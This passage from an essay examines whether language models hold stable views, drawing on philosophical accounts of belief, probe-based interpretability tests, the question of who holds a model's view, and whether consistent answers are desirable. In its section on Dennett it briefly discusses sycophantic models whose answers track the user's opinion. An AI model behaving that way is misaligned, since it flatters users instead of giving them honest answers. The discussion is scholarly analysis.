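The method looks for one path that works, so it doesn't measure how often such pressure succeeds. The researchers also didn't compare these propositions with trivial ones, and they acknowledge that a model might be far harder to talk out of arithmetic than out of a minor fact and still fail their test. Suspending judgement after a sceptical argument is also weak evidence of having had no belief. A philosophy student may concede in a seminar that she can't be certain the Earth is round, but still act on the belief that it is. The study is good evidence that a determined user can talk these models out of very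 secure statements, but weaker evidence that the models had no commitment to them beforehand.

### How much stability is enough?

People's answers to policy questions repeat only modestly more often than chance would predict, so a consistency standard strict enough to exclude every model would also exclude many people on many questions. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) describes an audience member objecting to the word "beliefs" for language models. The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or that they are consistent. Sceptics therefore need a standard and can't just point to variation, although the reply doesn't show that models have views.

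Whether a model holds a view is better judged by whether its answer would have been the same if something irrelevant, such as the order of the options, had been different than by how long the answer lasts. A model can change its answer because of a strong argument and still pass this test, but it fails if it reverses because "yes" has moved from first place to second. Duration is a poor standard because a person can hold a view for a few hours before being talked out of it, and a recorded announcement can repeat one answer for years without holding any view.

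Models are unusually easy to test in this way. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that each new conversation starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. A researcher can therefore put two wordings of a question to what is in effect the same respondent at the same moment. A person's second answer, by contrast, may reflect a change of mind or a memory of the first. A model with the same consistency score as a person therefore isn't necessarily as settled in its views.

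Under this standard, holding a view is still a matter of degree. A rewording that reverses a small lean can leave a large one almost unchanged. The arithmetic does not determine how large a lean must be to count as a view, though it is natural to count only the large one.

### Belief as a pattern of tendencies

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and so about what a model would need, besides stable answers, to have one. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, treats a belief as something like a personality trait. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to tend to call them hideous, refuse to wear them, recoil from them and think less of a friend's taste if they buy a pair. On his view, no single tendency is essential, and it doesn't matter what kind of brain or program produces them.

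Schwitzgebel thinks conscious experience is part of the pattern, and expects people to disagree for a long time about whether machines have any. He therefore coins the term "belief*", with an asterisk, for a state that has the right behaviour and leaves experience aside. A language model believes* something if it

- consistently affirms it when asked directly,
- often affirms it when it bears on another question,
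- rarely denies it or claims not to know,
- commonly draws the obvious inferences from it, and
- keeps these tendencies relatively stable unless it meets contrary evidence.

One of the five conditions is stability, which need only be relative. When he asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes chose waffles, sometimes eggs, and sometimes declined to choose unless pressed. He concludes that it probably had no belief* about this. By contrast, he finds that models are very stable in affirming and reasoning from common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. He draws no sharp line between the two cases and recommends ascribing a belief* when the pattern is good enough for the purpose at hand.

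The pattern can also be partly present. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but tend to act as if they thought otherwise. He regards these as in-between cases, where it isn't quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that they lack it. If the same reasoning extends to preferences, much of the evidence on models looks similar. GPT-5.5's ratings of leisure activities predicted which ones it picked, yet it mostly described the picks as random. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested ranked outcomes in an orderly way but worked no harder for the ones they ranked high.

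Critics such as Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject the idea that a belief is just such a pattern. They contrast it with the view that a belief is whatever inside the believer causes the pattern. The disagreement matters in practice for models, because two networks could give identical answers to every question tested, for very different internal reasons, and then answer a new question differently.

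### Belief as a useful prediction

Daniel Dennett proposed a more practical test. In a 1981 passage that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, he wrote that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. This makes predictability part of holding a view, but ascribing the view has to predict behaviour better than simpler explanations do. If a model always picks the first option, the order of the options already predicts its answers, so ascribing opinions to it adds nothing. But if a model opposes the death penalty however the question is worded, in essays and in comments on particular cases, ascribing that view to it is the simplest way to predict all these responses.

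The case is less clear for sycophantic models, whose answers on gun control may be easier to predict from the user's opinion than from any opinion attributed to the model. If so, the model has no view on gun control by Dennett's test, though it may count as wanting to please the user.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers leaves open whether models have real minds. He says a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as expressing that belief, and argues that the models people talk to have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He thinks a consistent core is enough to support many of these, though models will lack them in areas where they are too inconsistent. If he is right, sceptics have to make their case separately for each subject. Goldstein and Levinstein are more tentative about whether models' outputs are stable enough to explain by goals, and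 do not consider the data decisive.

### Belief as something inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, which gives them a reason to report what they believe, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. However, researchers can read and alter every number inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal signal that marks sentences as true or false, which a separate small program called a probe tries to read. They set four requirements, each of which a signal can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

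- **Accuracy:** the signal is mostly right on matters where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it stays the same when a sentence is reworded and reverses when the sentence is negated.
- **Uniformity:** one method of reading it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing text. If researchers push the signal for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain.

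High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that had reached over 80% accuracy on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

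Probes are harder to check on opinions than on facts. "Humans have free will" has no agreed answer, so researchers can't use it to check a probe. They would have to check the probe on settled facts and assume uniformity, meaning that it works the same way on disputed questions. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity even among simple sentences about cities. They also warn that a probe could learn to detect what most Westerners believe. Researchers couldn't distinguish this from detecting truth on settled facts, but on a question like the death penalty they would mistake public opinion for the model's own view.

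Ruling this out requires behavioural evidence, such as whether changing the signal changes the advice the model gives. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* makes the general case for combining behavioural evidence with evidence from interpretability. Even a successful result wouldn't mean that the view has to last, since Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must be stable over time.

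### Who would hold the view?

"The model" can refer to several things, and the same answers can be stable for one of them and unstable for another. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates. One is the trained network, the fixed set of learned numbers used in every conversation. Chalmers rejects it as the thing people talk to, partly because it produces very different behaviour in different contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may pass between data centres and a single chip serves many users. The remaining candidates are the conversation and the character.

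Suppose an assistant is asked in 1,000 conversations whether zoos should close. It first answers "yes" in 600 and "no" in 400, and keeps to that answer for the rest of each conversation. It always answers that torture is wrong. When assigned roles, the same network plays zookeepers, animal-rights campaigners and torturers, and answers as those characters would.

| Candidate | Answers that must agree | Should zoos close? | Is torture wrong? |
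|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | All of them, in every role | No view | No view |
| One conversation with the assistant | Those in that conversation | 600 conversations hold "yes", 400 hold "no" | Each holds "yes" |
| Assistant character | The assistant's, in all conversations | No settled view | Holds "yes" |

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that the trained network itself holds the views it states, but this shows little, because the same is true of any network that can play many roles. Their case is much weaker for a model within a single conversation. Agreement between answers in a conversation is weak evidence that the model holds a view, though, because the earlier answer is part of the prompt and the model can repeat it. A better test is whether the model later answers a related question, or acts, in line with its first answer.

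It is also unclear whether a conversation contains anything that could hold a view. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the apparent conversational partner is an illusion, since different data centres may handle successive steps and share only a transcript. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript connects the steps. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the first 100, it draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. The processing is therefore rich, but a second copy of the network would compute the same numbers from the same text, apart from rounding, so the links don't clearly add anything lasting beyond the text and the network.

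Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, avoid the problem by attributing the mind to the character, which they think emerges in the conversation between the user and the model. They compare the character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men take on in turn. On their view, it doesn't matter which machine produces the next line if enough of the character's memories and tendencies carry over.

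Asking a model what it is won't establish the answer, because its reply may only reflect which use of "I" its training favoured. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models to use "I" for their weights, for a single instance or for a whole family of models, among other things.

For most questions about stated views, it is most useful to treat the assistant character as the holder of the view. Someone who asks what Claude thinks about zoos wants to know what it will say tomorrow and to other people, which a single conversation can't establish. They aren't asking what Claude would write in the role of a zookeeper.

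### An undecided person and a pollster

Someone who has never thought about zoos may still tell a pollster that they should be closed. On Zaller and Feldman's account, the person may care steadily about both animal welfare and endangered species but have thought only of the first when asked, so the answer is neither random nor a settled opinion.

A model could be in the same position. If it reverses its answer on zoos but always agrees that animal suffering is bad and that extinction is a loss, it has no view on zoos but may still hold views on those two considerations. Testing only the final verdict would miss those views, so researchers could also ask about each consideration separately and check whether the answers stay the same across wordings.

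An undecided person can notice the conflict, think it through and keep the conclusion. A model can do the same within a conversation, but unless the service stores the conclusion, the next conversation starts from the same undecided state that training produced.

### An actor in a role

Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's answers are role-play. If so, nobody seems to hold the views in those answers, just as an actor who plays Macbeth doesn't think murder is a good way to gain the throne, however convincingly he speaks the lines.

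An actor, though, has opinions of his own, and they explain why he takes the part, how he plays it and what he says after the performance. Keeling and Street make the same point about two friends playing *Dungeons & Dragons*. Ascribing desires to the friends' characters helps predict the game, but ascribing them to the friends predicts it equally well, and also predicts what happens when one of them steps out of character to complain about the rules. There is therefore no need to count the characters as two additional minds.

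Some researchers argue that a chatbot has no equivalent of a player whose opinions are separate from those of the character being played. Citing Marks and colleagues, they note that outside dialogues between a user and an assistant, post-trained models behave much like base models and show no coherent psychology. If so, there is no other set of opinions behind the character, and the views belong either to the character or to no one.

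Keeling and Street choose the character because its behaviour can show that people's guesses about it are wrong. For example, two users can each guess whether an assistant will refuse a request, and then check. Keeling and Street contrast the character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, because two castaways would have no reason to agree on what Wilson thinks.

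Making predictions about the assistant that could turn out wrong is enough to distinguish it from a volleyball, but not from a character in a serial novel, because readers can also predict what a detective will do and the next chapter can prove them wrong. Readers deny that the detective has beliefs because the novelist accounts for everything he does. The argument that the assistant has beliefs therefore depends mostly on the claim that nothing with its own psychology produces the assistant's behavior as the novelist produces the detective's. This is an empirical claim about networks that researchers understand poorly. The argument also assumes Dennett's view of belief, as Keeling and Street acknowledge. Someone who rejects that view can still learn from the exchange while treating it as make-believe, as Mallory (2023) does in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*.

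### A committee and its agenda

Three councillors have enough money for one project: a library, a park or a road. Ann prefers them in that order. Bob's order is park, road, library, and Cat's is road, library, park. They vote between two of the options, then between the winner and the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library or park | Library | Library or road | Road |
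| Park or road | Park | Park or library | Library |
| Library or road | Road | Road or park | Park |

Each councillor's preferences are consistent, but the order of the votes decides the outcome. The committee has no preference among the three options, so its decision isn't a view, even though anyone who knows the members and the agenda can predict it with certainty.

A committee that votes by majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even though each member's preferences are consistent, and the order of the votes can then decide the outcome. If a network contains many possible speakers, it could give inconsistent answers in the same way. The comparison is loose, because capable models' choices between pairs of outcomes contain few such cycles. Their answers depend more on the position of the options and on the format.

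When a committee votes, its rules make the result its official position, and the members have to act on it. No comparable rule makes one of a model's thousand answers on zoos its official position. A company could establish an official position by writing it down, training the assistant to give it and correcting answers that depart from it, though it might be more accurate to call that position the company's than the model's.

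### Is more consistency desirable?

People act on models' answers even if the models hold no views. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. Sometimes it argued for doing so and sometimes against. The researchers showed people one of these answers before asking them to judge such a dilemma. The advice shifted their judgements even when they knew a chatbot had written it, and they underestimated its influence. Chance differences in phrasing or sampling could decide which way someone is pushed on a serious moral question.

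This is a strong reason to want advice that doesn't depend on phrasing, but not a reason to give every user the same verdict. If a million people ask about zoos and the model always favours closing them, it pushes all of them towards that view. If it favours closing them 60% of the time, it pushes 600,000 people towards closing zoos and 400,000 towards keeping them open, a net difference of 200,000. Each user is pushed just as hard, but public opinion as a whole moves less. Consistency protects individuals from arbitrary answers, but it also gives the company behind the model more influence over public opinion.

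Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that AI systems should be able to serve people with different values and perspectives. They distinguish three ways a model can do this: setting out the range of reasonable answers, taking on a particular perspective when asked, or giving answers in the same proportions as a particular population does.

Only the last of these, matching the distribution of views in a population, conflicts directly with consistency. If the population is divided 60 to 40, two of the model's answers to the same question will disagree almost half the time. This variation is useful for simulating a survey, but a person seeking advice would get an answer that depends on chance. A model that sets out the range of reasonable answers can be entirely consistent if it gives the same positions similar weight however the question is worded. A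 model that adopts perspectives on request can also be consistent, as long as its perspective changes only in response to the request and not to an incidental detail about the user.

Describing several positions is of little use when a system has to act. If a hospital uses a model to rank patients by urgency, two patients with the same symptoms should get the same priority, however the nurse worded the notes. The hospital would still have to check that the priority is right, because a model trained only for consistency can make the same mistake with every patient.
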